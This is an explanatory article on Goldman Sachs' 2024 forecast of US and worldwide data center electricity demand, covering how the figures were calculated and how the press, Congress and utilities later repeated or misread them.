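# How the press, policymakers and industry used Carly Davenport's Goldman Sachs forecast of AI power demand

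## What the April 2024 report forecast and how it was calculated

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data and run websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI). Total US electricity demand had barely grown for a decade when the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge* (Davenport, Singer and colleagues, 2024) on 28 April 2024. The report forecast that data centers would help demand grow again, using 8% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 3% in 2022. It also forecast that data centers' electricity demand worldwide would rise 160% between 2023 and 2030. Journalists, officials and industry analysts have since quoted these forecasts, which cover all data center use, not only AI, and come from a model that Davenport's own team did not build.

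Carly Davenport, the first author, is Goldman's US utilities analyst; Bloomberg Law's *Renewable Power Is Fastest Way to Feed US AI Needs, Goldman Says* (2025) gives her title as head of US power and utilities research. The April 2024 report, part of a series called "Generational Growth", is equity research, written to help investors choose stocks. It is marked for Goldman's clients only, though the bank also put a redacted version on its public website. The authors highlighted 16 stocks with a "Buy" rating, in sectors that they expected to profit from the new demand. Goldman warns on the front page that it does business, and seeks more, with the companies it covers, and that this may affect its objectivity. The report's longest example is about Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the large cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia. In the disclosures at the back, Goldman states that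 it or an affiliate was advising on a strategic matter involving Dominion. Goldman did not rate Dominion's stock in the report.

### Power, energy and growth rates

Power is the rate at which a plant can produce electricity or a data center draws it, and the report gives it in gigawatts (GW). Energy is the total amount produced or used over a period, and for a country it is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt sustained for a year (8,760 hours) is 8.76 TWh.

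Few plants run at full output all year, so two plants of the same size can supply very different amounts of electricity. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* defines a generator's capacity factor as the ratio of its actual output to the most it could have produced in the same period. A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 27% produces about 2.4 TWh a year, while a 1 GW gas plant with a capacity factor of 63% produces about 5.5 TWh.

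Analysts usually express growth as a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the steady yearly rate that would turn the first value into the last. They calculate it by dividing the last value by the first, taking the nth root, where n is the number of years, and subtracting one. Because each year's growth builds on the previous year's, 15% a year for seven years multiplies a quantity by about 2.66.

### The forecast in figures

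Davenport and colleagues gave three scenarios: a base case, which was their central estimate, a lower "bear" case and a higher "bull" case.

| | Bear case | Base case | Bull case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data center demand in 2030 | 276 TWh | 398 TWh | 533 TWh |
| Share of all US electricity demand in 2030 | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| Growth in US data center demand, 2023–2030 | 9% a year | 15% a year | 20% a year |
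| New US power plants for data centers, 2024–2030 | 23 GW | 47 GW | 57 GW |
| Spending on those plants | $24 billion | $50 billion | $65 billion |
| Growth in worldwide data center demand, 2023–2030 | 80% | 160% | 240% |
| The same growth in energy | 330 TWh | 650 TWh | 1,000 TWh |

US data centers use almost twice as much electricity in 2030 in the bull case as in the bear case, so quoting only the 8% figure leaves out much of the forecast's uncertainty. Worldwide, the base case would raise data centers' share of electricity demand from 1–2% to 3–4%. Goldman has since raised the worldwide growth figure to 220% in *GS SUSTAIN* (2026).

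Davenport's team forecast that total US power demand would reach 5,036 TWh in 2030, up from 4,733 TWh in its previous forecast. This meant growth of 2.4% a year from 2022, or about 21% over eight years. Data centers accounted for 0.9 percentage points of the annual growth, and the rest came from other sources, including new manufacturing and the shift to electric vehicles. The 47 GW of new plants forecast for data centers made up about 15% of all the net capacity the team expected the country to add by 2030, and the $50 billion investment in them made up about 8% of all spending on new generation.

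Goldman Sachs assumed that gas would supply 60% of the growth in data center demand and renewables 40%. On that assumption, data centers would need an extra 3.3 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day by 2030, equal to about a tenth of what US power plants were burning at the time. If gas supplied all of the growth, they would need an extra 5.5 billion cubic feet a day.

### The data center model

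The scenarios start from a model by GS SUSTAIN, Goldman's sustainability research team. Singer, Bingham and colleagues (2024) explain the model in a companion report published the same day, *AI/data centers' global power surge and the Sustainability impact*, and the April 2024 report repeats their explanation almost word for word. The model treats AI and ordinary computing separately. Of the 650 TWh of worldwide growth in the base case, AI accounts for about 200 and ordinary computing for about 450. Ordinary computing therefore makes up more than two-thirds of the growth, although the April 2024 report's title puts AI first, and AI accounts for only about a fifth of data center demand in 2030.

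The report forecast that ordinary computing would need much more electricity, even though the electricity use of the world's data centers had stayed roughly flat between 2015 and 2019 while their workload nearly tripled. In those years, large cloud data centers cut the electricity they needed for each unit of work by about 15% a year, and companies moved their computing into these centers from less efficient ones. By 2020 the cloud centers handled more than 90% of the work, so moving the rest could save little more electricity. Singer and colleagues estimated that efficiency gains fell to 1–2% a year in 2020–22. They inferred this rate from the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centers used about 350 TWh in 2022, and they warned that the reported data have gaps.

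For 2024–2030, the base case assumes that efficiency improves by 3% a year, the bear case assumes 7%, and the bull case assumes no improvement. The forecast depends heavily on this rate. If the workload grows 15% a year, the middle of the range that the model uses for the later 2020s, electricity use roughly doubles in seven years with efficiency gains of 3% a year, but does not grow with gains of 15%, as in 2015–19. The forecast also assumes that AI adds to ordinary computing and replaces very little of it. If people ask a chatbot instead of running a search, some of the 450 TWh would not be needed.

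For AI, the team combined two methods. The first counted AI servers, the specialized computers that train and run AI models. Goldman's technology analysts expected shipments of these servers to grow 76% a year in 2024–26. The team divided the servers into high-power and low-power types, and assumed that each would be replaced after five years and that efficiency would improve by 5–8% a year. The second method used another Goldman team's forecast of how much computing customers would want, and assumed that efficiency would improve by 8–15% a year. The team gave more weight to the first method in its final estimate.

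The two methods can give different results because each generation of servers draws more power but does far more computing. The report compares Nvidia's DGX A100, which draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, with the newer DGX B200, which draws up to 14.3 kilowatts and computes about 14 times as fast. Whether the switch to newer servers raises or lowers electricity use depends on how many of them people buy.

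Davenport and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who planned to buy ten AI servers when a new model comes out that is ten times as fast and costs five times as much. A customer with an unlimited budget still buys ten, spending five times as much as planned for ten times the computing, and is limited only by the supply of servers. A customer who needs no more computing than planned buys one and spends half as much, so demand is the limit. A customer with a fixed budget buys two and gets twice the computing.

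If each new server draws 2.2 times as much power as an old one, as with the two Nvidia machines, ten new servers use 2.2 times as much electricity as ten old ones. Two new servers use less than half as much as the ten old ones, and one uses about a fifth. Davenport and her colleagues wrote that their estimates imply a budget limit. They thought demand could be much higher if customers kept buying regardless of cost, or lower if better machines led customers to buy fewer.

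### From demand to 47 gigawatts of plants

The 47 GW is the capacity of the power plants that Davenport's team expected the country to build for data centers by 2030. It is much larger than the growth the team expected in the data centers' own power use. Readers can recalculate the figure from the assumptions published in the report.

Growth of 15% a year to 398 TWh in 2030 implies about 150 TWh in 2023, an increase of about 248 TWh. (The report gives the rate as 16% in one passage, but 15% fits its other numbers better.) Spread evenly over a year, 248 TWh is an average of about 28 GW, close to the 28.7 GW in the report's section on gas.

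Davenport's team assumed that existing plants could supply about half of the increase. It compared the regions where it expected data centers to be built with forecasts of each region's spare capacity from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. New plants would have to supply the remaining 49%, or about 122 TWh a year.

The team chose the mix of plants after looking at recent integrated resource plans, the long-term plans in which utilities tell state regulators how they will meet demand. It settled on 40% combined-cycle gas, 20% peaking gas, 25% solar and 15% wind. A combined-cycle plant uses the waste heat from its gas turbine to make more electricity, so it is efficient enough to run for much of the year. A peaking plant is cheaper to build but burns more fuel per unit of electricity. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly generator capacity factor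 data now available by fuel and technology* (2014) lists peaking plants among those with low capacity factors, along with solar and wind, whose output varies with the weather.

The team's percentages reproduce its plant count if they are shares of the electricity supplied. Dividing each share by a capacity factor then gives the size of the fleet:

| Type of plant | New capacity | Capacity factor | Output in a year | Construction cost |
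|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 9 GW | 63% | 50 TWh | $9.0 billion |
| Peaking gas | 19 GW | 15% | 25 TWh | $14.3 billion |
| Solar | 13 GW | 27% | 31 TWh | $16.9 billion |
| Wind | 6 GW | 35% | 18 TWh | $9.6 billion |
| Total | 47 GW | 30% | 124 TWh | $49.8 billion |

The 47 GW of plants would thus produce about 124 TWh a year, an average of 14 GW, which matches the 49% share apart from rounding. Peaking plants account for much of the difference between capacity and average output, since they make up two-fifths of the capacity but supply one-fifth of the electricity. The costs add up to the report's $50 billion.

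The total depends heavily on the choice of plants. Combined-cycle plants alone, at the same 63%, could supply the same electricity with about 22 GW. *AI/data centers' global power surge* (Rangan, Davenport and colleagues, 2024), a Goldman update from that November, used capacity factors of 75% for combined-cycle gas and 25% for peaking gas in an analysis of costs. With those values, and the update's similar ones for solar and wind, the original mix of plants would need only about 39 GW. US combined-cycle plants averaged 57% in 2022, according to the American Public Power Association's *Average Utilization Rate for Combined-Cycle Natural Gas Turbine Plants Rises*, and using that lower figure would raise the requirement slightly. But the average includes older, less efficient plants, so 63% is not an unreasonable guess for new ones.

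The misreading is harder to spot because 47 GW happens to be close to the projected average draw of US data centers in 2030. In the base case, they use 398 TWh that year, which averages about 45 GW. But the 45 GW is the draw of every US data center, old and new, while the 47 GW is the capacity of new plants that would serve about half of the growth. Other Goldman forecasts do measure draw, so their figures aren't comparable with the 47 GW. For example, Goldman's commodities analysts expect US data center demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027.

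US data center demand grows by about 384 TWh in the bull case, over 50% more than in the base case, but the plant count is only about 20% higher. Existing plants must therefore cover more of the growth in the bull case, or new plants must run for more of the year. Spending per gigawatt is also higher, which suggests fewer cheap peaking plants.

Unlike the plant count, the gas estimate applies to all 28.7 GW of growth, because existing gas plants would also burn more fuel. The report uses fuel rates of 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour for combined-cycle plants and 10,000 for peaking plants. At those rates, gas plants supplying 60% of the 28.7 GW would burn about 3.3 trillion Btu a day. A cubic foot of gas holds roughly 1,000 Btu, so this equals the estimated 3.3 billion cubic feet a day.

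The forecast was based partly on plans that utilities had already filed, so it cannot have caused those plans. Davenport and colleagues list large ones from Duke Energy, Georgia Power, Dominion and others, for many gigawatts of new gas, solar, wind and storage.

### Who made which number

Goldman Sachs' *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (2024), the bank's public summary from May of that year, attributes the figures to three linked reports led by Davenport, Brian Singer and the European utilities analyst Alberto Gandolfi. Davenport and Singer are also authors on each other's reports.

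GS SUSTAIN, under Singer, built the data center model that produced the 160%, the 650 TWh and the split between AI and ordinary computing. Davenport's utilities team produced the forecast of total US demand, the 47 GW and the $50 billion, and Singer and colleagues credit that team with the US growth rates in their own report. The 8% is the 398 TWh of data center demand from the GS SUSTAIN model divided by the 5,036 TWh of total demand from Davenport's team, so an error in either forecast would change it.

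## How the press and climate arguments repeated the figures

Most people who quoted the forecast seem to have got it from a short web article that Goldman Sachs published on 14 May 2024, about two weeks after the research reports. The US report alone ran to 43 pages before the bank redacted it, whereas the article covers three reports and can be read in a few minutes. It opens with the claim that a query to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, needs "nearly 10 times as much electricity" as a Google search, a comparison readers can understand without knowing about power grids.

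That opening makes the article's influence fairly easy to trace, because Davenport and colleagues had put the comparison at 6 to 10 times. A writer who credits Goldman with "nearly 10 times" was probably using the article or a source based on it. EUCI's *AI is poised to drive a doubling in data center electricity demand*, which reached an electricity industry audience by July 2024, quotes the opening lines and the sentence about $50 billion of new generation. The law firm Foley & Lardner copied the first sentence word for word in a post on AI's power needs. Some writers did use the longer report, since they cite 47 GW of new plants, a figure that appears there and not in the article.

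### How AI got the credit for the whole 160%

The article's headline is "AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand", but AI accounts for only about 200 of the 650 TWh of growth in the GS SUSTAIN model. The model's numbers imply that the world's data centers used roughly 406 TWh in 2023. From that base, ordinary computing alone would raise demand by about 110%, and AI would add about 50%. Davenport's team had named AI, broader demand, and slower gains in efficiency as causes on the front page of its report.

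The headline has some basis, because AI was the new element in the forecast and its electricity use grows from almost nothing. The article also gives the 200 TWh figure further down, so a careful reader could correct the headline's impression. But Goldman left the range of 80% to 240% out of the article, so even a careful reader would miss it.

Other outlets kept the headline's version. CREtech's *AI Set to Propel 160% Surge in Data Center Power Demand* (2024) repeated it for the property technology industry. In *AI will account for 19% of data center power demand by 2028*, a July 2024 story for the Philippine news site Rappler, Ayag (2024) wrote that AI alone would raise consumption by as much as 200 TWh a year. Ayag then wrote that "this increase" would reach 160%, treating two numbers that measure different things as one.

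Goldman Sachs also attributed the growth to AI in the title of *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025). The text puts AI at 14% of data centers' power use at the time and 27% by 2027, which is hard to square with the title. It also gives the growth as "as much as 165%", which makes a central estimate read like a maximum.

The 160% figure was still circulating on 27 October 2025, when the Indian news agency ANI reported on a newer Goldman document. The Tribune's *AI Data centers to drive 160% surge in power demand by 2030* (2025), which carries the ANI story, quotes Goldman as saying that energy-intensive AI data centers would drive the increase. In the newer document, Goldman estimated that about 60% of the growth would need new plants, compared with 49% in the April 2024 report, so it had updated part of the analysis and kept the old headline number. Neither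 Rappler nor The Tribune printed a range.

### The missing "a year"

In the May article, Goldman mistakenly wrote that US demand "will rise roughly 2.4%" between 2022 and 2030. The forecast was for 2.4% a year, or about 21% in total.

Other figures in the article show that the lower total cannot be right. If total demand grew by only 2.4% while data centers' share of it rose from 3% to 8%, data centers alone would have added about 5% to the country's 2022 demand, more than twice the total growth.

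The mistake does not seem to have spread. Ayag took several numbers from the article, but not this one. In 2025 Goldman Sachs Asset Management, a separate arm of the bank, correctly gave the 2.4% as a compound annual rate. Perhaps others did not repeat it because a rise of 2.4% in eight years is too small to support a story about a surge.

The Asset Management text attributes about two thirds of the growth in US power consumption to AI-related demand, in the same sentence as the 2.4% figure. In Davenport's forecast, data centers of every kind contribute 0.9 of the 2.4 percentage points, or three eighths. The two-thirds figure has its own footnote, so it may come from another forecast, but few readers will notice the distinction.

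### 47 gigawatts in The New Republic

The New Republic's *What If Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers?*, from December 2024, attacks the kind of forecast Goldman had made. It compares the AI build-out to the laying of fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, when companies and even the US Commerce Department repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. By 2002, only 2.7% of the recently laid fiber was in use. The article argues that utilities profit from building, oil and gas companies want new customers, and technology companies have an interest in locking in a style of AI that only they can afford. Inflated forecasts could therefore lead to the construction of gas plants that run for decades whether or not anyone needs them. The article quotes the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey in support.

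The magazine misreports Goldman's number when it says data centers "will require an additional 47 GW of power through 2030". Goldman's 47 GW was the capacity of new power plants. Davenport's team expected the power that data centers draw to grow by only about 28 GW, so the magazine overstates the growth by roughly two thirds.

The original meaning would have supported The New Republic's argument better, since the magazine's worry is about power plants that outlast the demand for them. The next sentence also gets a figure wrong. It describes US electricity demand growing "by 456 percent", or 128 GW, in five years. US demand already averages more than 450 GW, so adding 128 GW would be a rise of less than 30%.

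### Where the ChatGPT comparison came from

The article's most repeated claim, that a ChatGPT query uses 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and a Google search uses 0.3 Wh, is the least related to the forecast. Goldman did not produce either figure. ZME Science traces the Google search figure to one that Google released in 2009 through its executive Urs Hölzle. The ChatGPT figure goes back to a 2023 commentary by the data scientist Alex de Vries in the journal *Joule*.

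De Vries's figure was also an estimate rather than a measurement. He based it on a February 2023 estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis of how much computing ChatGPT needed. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI on 7 February 2025, sets out the assumptions. SemiAnalysis assumed that a typical query involved 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, so the answer would be about 1,500 words, far longer than most. De Vries then converted the computing into energy by assuming that the servers ran at full power.

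Davenport's team credited Google and SemiAnalysis under its chart, which is close to the true origin. In the May article Goldman credited the International Energy Agency (IEA) instead. After that the credit scattered:

- On 9 June 2024 the German agency dpa named Goldman and the Electric Power Research Institute, in a story that appeared as The Star's *Power grab* (2024).
- Ayag gave Goldman the tenfold ratio and the IEA the watt-hours.
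- Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* credits the IEA alone.
- heise online's *ChatGPT's power consumption* has the same 2.9 and 0.3 Wh from a study by BestBrokers.

Someone checking the claim could have found it under four names and taken that as confirmation. The figures match to the decimal, which suggests they were copied from one estimate.

### Newer estimates of a query

Epoch AI's own estimate is about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the old one. Epoch assumed that GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, uses 100 billion parameters for each token and does two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer takes 100 trillion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip could do that in a tenth of a second at top speed, but Epoch assumed that chips in service run at only a tenth of that speed, so the answer occupies one chip for a full second. With its share of the server and cooling, the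 chip draws about 1,050 watts, which over one second comes to about 0.3 Wh.

Much of this is informed guessing, since OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. Other reasonable assumptions give results from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Long inputs also raise the estimate. Epoch put a query with a 10,000-token document at about 2.5 Wh and one with 100,000 tokens at almost 40 Wh. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34 Wh per query, but he did not explain how OpenAI had arrived at that number. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* compared it with the 2009 search figure.

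Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power that servers drew while answering live prompts to the Gemini assistant. Their total included the processors and memory supporting the AI chips, idle machines held in reserve, and the overhead of cooling and power conversion. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, of which the AI chips used 0.14 Wh.

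The authors all work for Google, and they left out the energy used by training, outside networks and users' devices. They also calculated their median in an unusual way, by working out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranking the models by that average, and taking the average of the model that served the middle prompt. They preferred a median because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest. For the same reason, multiplying the 0.24 Wh median by the number of prompts would not give Google's total.

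Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. That implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, the month of Goldman's article, which is well above the 2.9 Wh that Goldman printed for ChatGPT. Gemini is a different product, but Goldman's figure may have been more reasonable at the time than it looks beside later ones.

In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft simulated queries to large open models running on busy servers. They estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh, and they call the 2.9 Wh figure outdated. When they raised the typical answer from 300 tokens to 5,000, as with models that reason at length before replying, the median rose to 3.91 Wh.

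By October 2026, the energy used by a single chatbot answer had become a rather narrow measure. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) adjusted 134 published estimates to count the same equipment, then compared them. A short chat answer comes out at 0.34 Wh, a reasoning answer at 4.7 Wh, and one coding agent task, which calls a model many times, at 150 Wh. The chat figure is fairly solid because five separate estimates for the main services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The reasoning figure rests almost entirely on one modeling study, and the agent figure on one analyst's own usage logs.

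The current ratio of an AI query's energy use to a web search's is unknown. Oviedo and colleagues think the 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh probably overstates the energy a search uses today, while Epoch AI notes that AI summaries may have increased it. A ratio of ten looks too high for a simple question if a search still takes 0.3 Wh, and much too low for an agent's task.

None of this lowers Goldman's forecast, which GS SUSTAIN built from server shipments and demand for computing, not from queries. Even at 2.9 Wh each, a billion queries a day, the volume OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in December 2024, would use about 1 TWh a year, or half a percent of the 200 TWh that Goldman expects AI to add. Goldman wrote in the article that a "coming sea change" in power use lay in the gap between a search and a chatbot query, but its own model gives little support for that. Agents could use far more power. Bahi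 calculates that they would draw about 63 GW if a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day to them.

### Emissions and their social cost

The climate figures come from the companion report by Singer and colleagues, who forecast that data centers' carbon dioxide emissions would more than double between 2022 and 2030. The increase would reach 215–220 million tons a year by 2030, equal to about 0.6% of the world's energy emissions. Goldman's May article kept the doubling but left out the tonnage and the percentage, so readers couldn't tell from it how large the increase would be.

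Singer's team began by assuming that fossil fuel plants would supply most of the extra electricity, which would raise emissions by 150% from 2023 to 2030. It then allowed for the renewable power that technology companies were likely to buy under long-term contracts, which would cover about 30% of data centers' needs. That lowered the estimated increase to about 100%, or 50% in the bear case and 210% in the bull case.

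The emissions estimate therefore depends on the share of power assumed to come from gas. Davenport's team assumed 60% gas for US growth, and Rangan and colleagues used a similar split worldwide in November 2024, with 60% from thermal plants, largely gas. Burning gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu. At the fuel rates in the US report, generating 60% of the 650 TWh from gas would emit around 165 million tons a year, and each ten-percentage-point change in the gas share would change that by about 27 million tons. The published estimate of 215–220 million tons is higher, probably because the companion report assumed less renewable power and because some countries would burn coal.

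RCR Wireless' *Power demand by DCs to surge 165% by 2030* mixes these assumptions. It presents the 215–220 million tons as a consequence of the 60% share, but the tonnage dates from April 2024, when Goldman forecast 160% growth and allowed about 30% for renewables. The site also describes the tons as an increase "through 2030", which readers could mistake for a cumulative total rather than the difference between one year's emissions and another's.

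The "social cost" of $125–140 billion, which the May article does include, is a cumulative total for 2024–30. Singer and colleagues took the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage, through effects such as lost crops, illness and floods. They applied it to the growth in emissions over those years and discounted later years at 7–10%. At $190 a ton, the extra emissions in 2030 alone would do about $41 billion of damage. They meant the total as a benchmark for investors, because AI and data centers would have to produce benefits worth at least that much to make up for the damage. But the total covers all data centers. If AI's electricity is as dirty as the rest, it accounts for about 67 million tons of the added emissions a year, or 0.2% of energy emissions.

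Journalists warning about AI's footprint mostly cited Goldman's electricity figures instead. An NPR story of 12 July 2024, on Michigan Public's site (2024), credits Goldman with the tenfold comparison, notes that most US power comes from fossil fuels, and cites Google's disclosure that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019. That September, *The Guardian* calculated that emissions from data centers owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple were 7.62 times what the companies had reported for 2020–22. CleanTechnica (2024) and O'Meara, writing for Asia Financial, both repeated *The Guardian*'s finding and added the tenfold ratio and the 160% forecast. Readers could easily mistake the 160% for a forecast of emissions when it appears beside a finding about them, but it is a forecast of electricity use.

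Writers who call AI's footprint small also seem not to have used the 0.6% figure, though it would support their case. They focus instead on the energy used by a single query. Elsworth and colleagues compare a Gemini prompt to less than nine seconds of television, and Epoch AI compares its figure of 0.3 Wh per query with the 28,000 Wh that an average US household uses in a day. For AI's overall use, Epoch cited a Goldman estimate that AI data centers would use about 11 TWh in 2024, or 0.3% of US electricity. It also cited projections of around 10% by 2030, and so declined to dismiss concern about AI's overall use.

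## Congress, grid planning and the claim that power limits AI

Newspapers and websites often repeated Goldman's forecast, but members of Congress and their witnesses seem to have rarely used it. Its clearest appearance in the congressional record is an endnote in written testimony for a House hearing on 1 April 2025. The witness was arguing that AI was not the main cause of rising electricity demand.

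### The forecast in congressional hearings

That witness was Mark Mills, who runs an energy think tank called the National Center for Energy Analytics and told the committee that he was also a director of an oil-field services company. In *Testimony of Mark P. Mills for "America's AI Moonshot"*, Mills (2025) wrote that ordinary computing would still use more than 70% of all digital electricity in 2030, and cited Goldman's May 2024 article. Goldman's forecast supports this, since it has AI using only about a fifth of data centers' electricity that year. Two paragraphs earlier, though, Mills attributed "well over 90 percent" of the expected growth to conventional computing and communications without giving a source. In Goldman's model, ordinary computing accounts for about 69% of the growth in data center demand.

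Mills had written the passage for the magazine *Dakota Digital Review* in October 2024, and attached the article to his testimony. His main argument was that most of the new power would come from natural gas and that the government should remove regulatory barriers to building it. The Goldman citation has little bearing on that argument. To show how much power the country needed, Mills used a larger number, saying new data centers would need 70–130 GW more capacity than grid planners had expected two years before. When Representative Gary Palmer asked about this, Mills gave a range of 60–130 GW, credited it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and said it also covered manufacturing and electrification.

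Nobody named Goldman Sachs aloud at the hearing, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *America's AI Moonshot* (2025). The chairman, Eric Burlison, relied on an Energy Department report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), which estimated that data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7–12% in 2028. A committee staff memo had given members no demand forecast.

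Josh Levi, president of the data center industry's trade association, used a forecast from the consulting firm McKinsey that US data center demand would grow from 25 GW in 2024 to 80 GW in 2030, and asked Congress for faster permits for power plants and transmission lines (*Written Testimony of Josh Levi*, 2025). In June 2025 Randy Weber, who chairs the energy subcommittee of the House science committee, used the same two numbers to argue for nuclear power (*Opening Statement of Energy Subcommittee Chairman Randy Weber*). He credited them only to "a leading consulting company", presumably McKinsey.

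A House energy subcommittee met on 4 June 2024, three weeks after Goldman's web article on the forecast. Tom Hassenboehler, a witness for a coalition of electricity customers, cited a different Goldman Sachs forecast, that AI could raise GDP by 7%. Miller's *Transcript* (2024) also records the chairman, Jeff Duncan, saying that "by some estimates" national demand would grow 5% a year, about double the rate in Davenport's forecast. Members' estimates of data centers' future share of US electricity ranged from 9% to 12%, above Goldman's 8%, according to Latitude Media's *Bad data means bad predictions, experts advise Congress on AI load growth*. The Republican majority entered a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, into the record.

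Searching later hearings for "Goldman" can also produce false matches. *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record of a hearing on 9 April 2025, lists a Representative Goldman among the members present.

The Senate heard similar arguments. A week after Goldman's article appeared, Mills (2024), in *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, told senators that the country could no longer consider replacing conventional power plants. He didn't mention Goldman. He estimated data centers' electricity use from how much companies were spending on them, and showed a chart from a forecast he had published in 2013. In July 2025 Mike Lee, chairman of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, said that some expected US electricity demand to grow 25% in five years, which is about 4.6% a year.

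Davenport's 2.4% a year looks modest beside these numbers. By May 2026 it was below the whole range of 3.7% to 15% in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Majority Memorandum for May 13, 2026, Subcommittee on Energy Hearing* (2026). That may be one reason few speakers used Davenport's figure. Most of them wanted Congress to act quickly, and they could easily find larger forecasts, including one from a government laboratory.

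Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen, the Democrats' witness in April 2025, distrusted all such forecasts. In *Congressional Testimony On Artificial Intelligence Data Center Energy Needs*, he called the projections "wildly scattered" and warned that households could end up paying for power plants nobody needed. He reminded the committee that analysts had expected the internet to cause a surge in electricity demand in the early 2000s, but demand then stayed flat for two decades. He could also have cited Goldman's own wide range for 2030.

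### Why the forecast adds little to a utility's case

Davenport and colleagues at Goldman Sachs wrote that utilities' resource plans and grid operators' higher demand forecasts had partly "signaled" the need for new capacity. If a utility asked a regulator to approve new plants or power lines and cited the report in support, the report could look like outside confirmation that they are needed, even though part of its evidence came from utilities' own plans.

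The report gives Dominion Energy as an example. In 2022 Dominion said it might not have enough transmission lines to supply new data centers in eastern Loudoun County, Virginia, and it paused new connections there. It decided two 500-kilovolt lines would solve the problem. PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC, agreed to speed up the process. Dominion later ended the pause. PJM then held a competitive auction for longer-term projects, which led to $5 billion of transmission work, about half of it for Dominion.

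Most of the evidence in this account comes from Dominion or PJM. In 2023 Dominion gave PJM a 15-year forecast that its data center demand would rise from about 3.4 GW that year to 7.0 GW in 2030. Davenport's team charted that forecast, then charted PJM's forecast of peak demand in Dominion's area. The two forecasts are probably not independent, because Dominion supplies PJM with data center forecasts. If Dominion told Virginia's regulator that Goldman Sachs also expected rapid growth, Dominion would partly be repeating its own forecast.

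Dominion also has a reason to forecast high demand, because regulated utilities earn a return on what they build. It had told investors that it earns fairly low margins on the electricity it sells to data centers, and that it benefits mainly from the investment they require in power plants and the grid.

Davenport and her colleagues also used the PJM auction to estimate costs elsewhere. PJM expected 7.5 GW of new data center demand in its region, so they divided the $5 billion by 7.5 GW and applied the result to the 28.7 GW of growth they forecast nationally. This gave an estimate of $19 billion in transmission spending by 2030. But PJM had said it also needed the projects because 11 GW of the region's power plants were due to close. If the $5 billion is spread evenly across all 18.5 GW, the national estimate falls to about $8 billion. An even split is a rough assumption, but the $19 billion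 estimate clearly depends on attributing the whole cost to data centers.

The national forecast of data center demand is less circular, because GS SUSTAIN's model did not rely on utilities' plans. Davenport's team assumed that only 15% of the new demand, or about 4.3 GW, would be in PJM's territory. Dominion's forecast alone would account for about 85% of that, so the team cannot simply have added up utilities' predictions. By April 2025 Representative Julie Fedorchak, a former utility regulator, was telling colleagues that PJM expected its peak demand to rise from 150 GW to 185 GW in five years. That 35 GW increase covers every kind of customer, but it is larger than all the data center growth Goldman had forecast for the country.

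The forecast's mix of power plants depends more on utilities' plans, though Davenport's team did not copy them. The plans listed in the report add up to about 21 GW of gas and 57 GW of renewables, which makes gas a little over a quarter of the total. In the team's forecast, gas plants make up 28 of the 47 GW. The analysts gave gas a larger share of the power for data centers because, according to the report, it is relatively cheap and reliable. A utility that wanted to build gas plants could therefore find more support in the report than in the plans it lists.

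The gas pipeline forecast has a similar problem. Davenport's team estimated that pipeline companies might have to build 6.1 billion cubic feet a day of new capacity to deliver the extra 3.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The new capacity exceeds the extra gas because the team assumed that power plants would reserve enough pipeline space to run at full output. Peaking plants account for about three quarters of the new capacity, although they would seldom use all of it. The team said pipeline companies had told it that customers now often contract for peak demand, and it singled out Williams, which owns a major pipeline along the East Coast.

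Williams made the same case to Congress in a letter included in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Powering AI* (2024), a collection of documents that members submitted for the June 2024 hearing. The company argued that planners must build for peak demand and asked for faster pipeline permits. It wrote that data centers would add nearly 30 GW of demand by 2030 and could require up to 4 billion cubic feet of gas a day.

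These numbers are close to Goldman's, but the resemblance isn't evidence of Goldman's influence. Williams didn't cite the bank, and the letter credits the 30 GW to a page Williams published in early March, before Goldman's report came out. If Williams had cited Goldman on pipelines, Congress would have heard Williams's own view of peak contracts presented as an analyst's finding.

Other documents from the same hearing give reasons to doubt utilities' forecasts. An April 2024 news article is headlined "Microsoft says Georgia may be overestimating data center load growth", and Georgia Power's plan is among those Davenport's team listed. Another article reports that AEP Ohio had received inquiries about 30 GW of new service, slightly more than the growth Goldman forecast for all US data centers combined. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project, so such inquiries can greatly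 overstate demand.

Congress has since taken up the quality of forecasts and who pays if they are wrong. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Majority Memorandum for April 29, 2026, Subcommittee on Energy Hearing* (2026) lists bills including a Load Forecasting Enhancement Act and a Rate Payer Protection Act.

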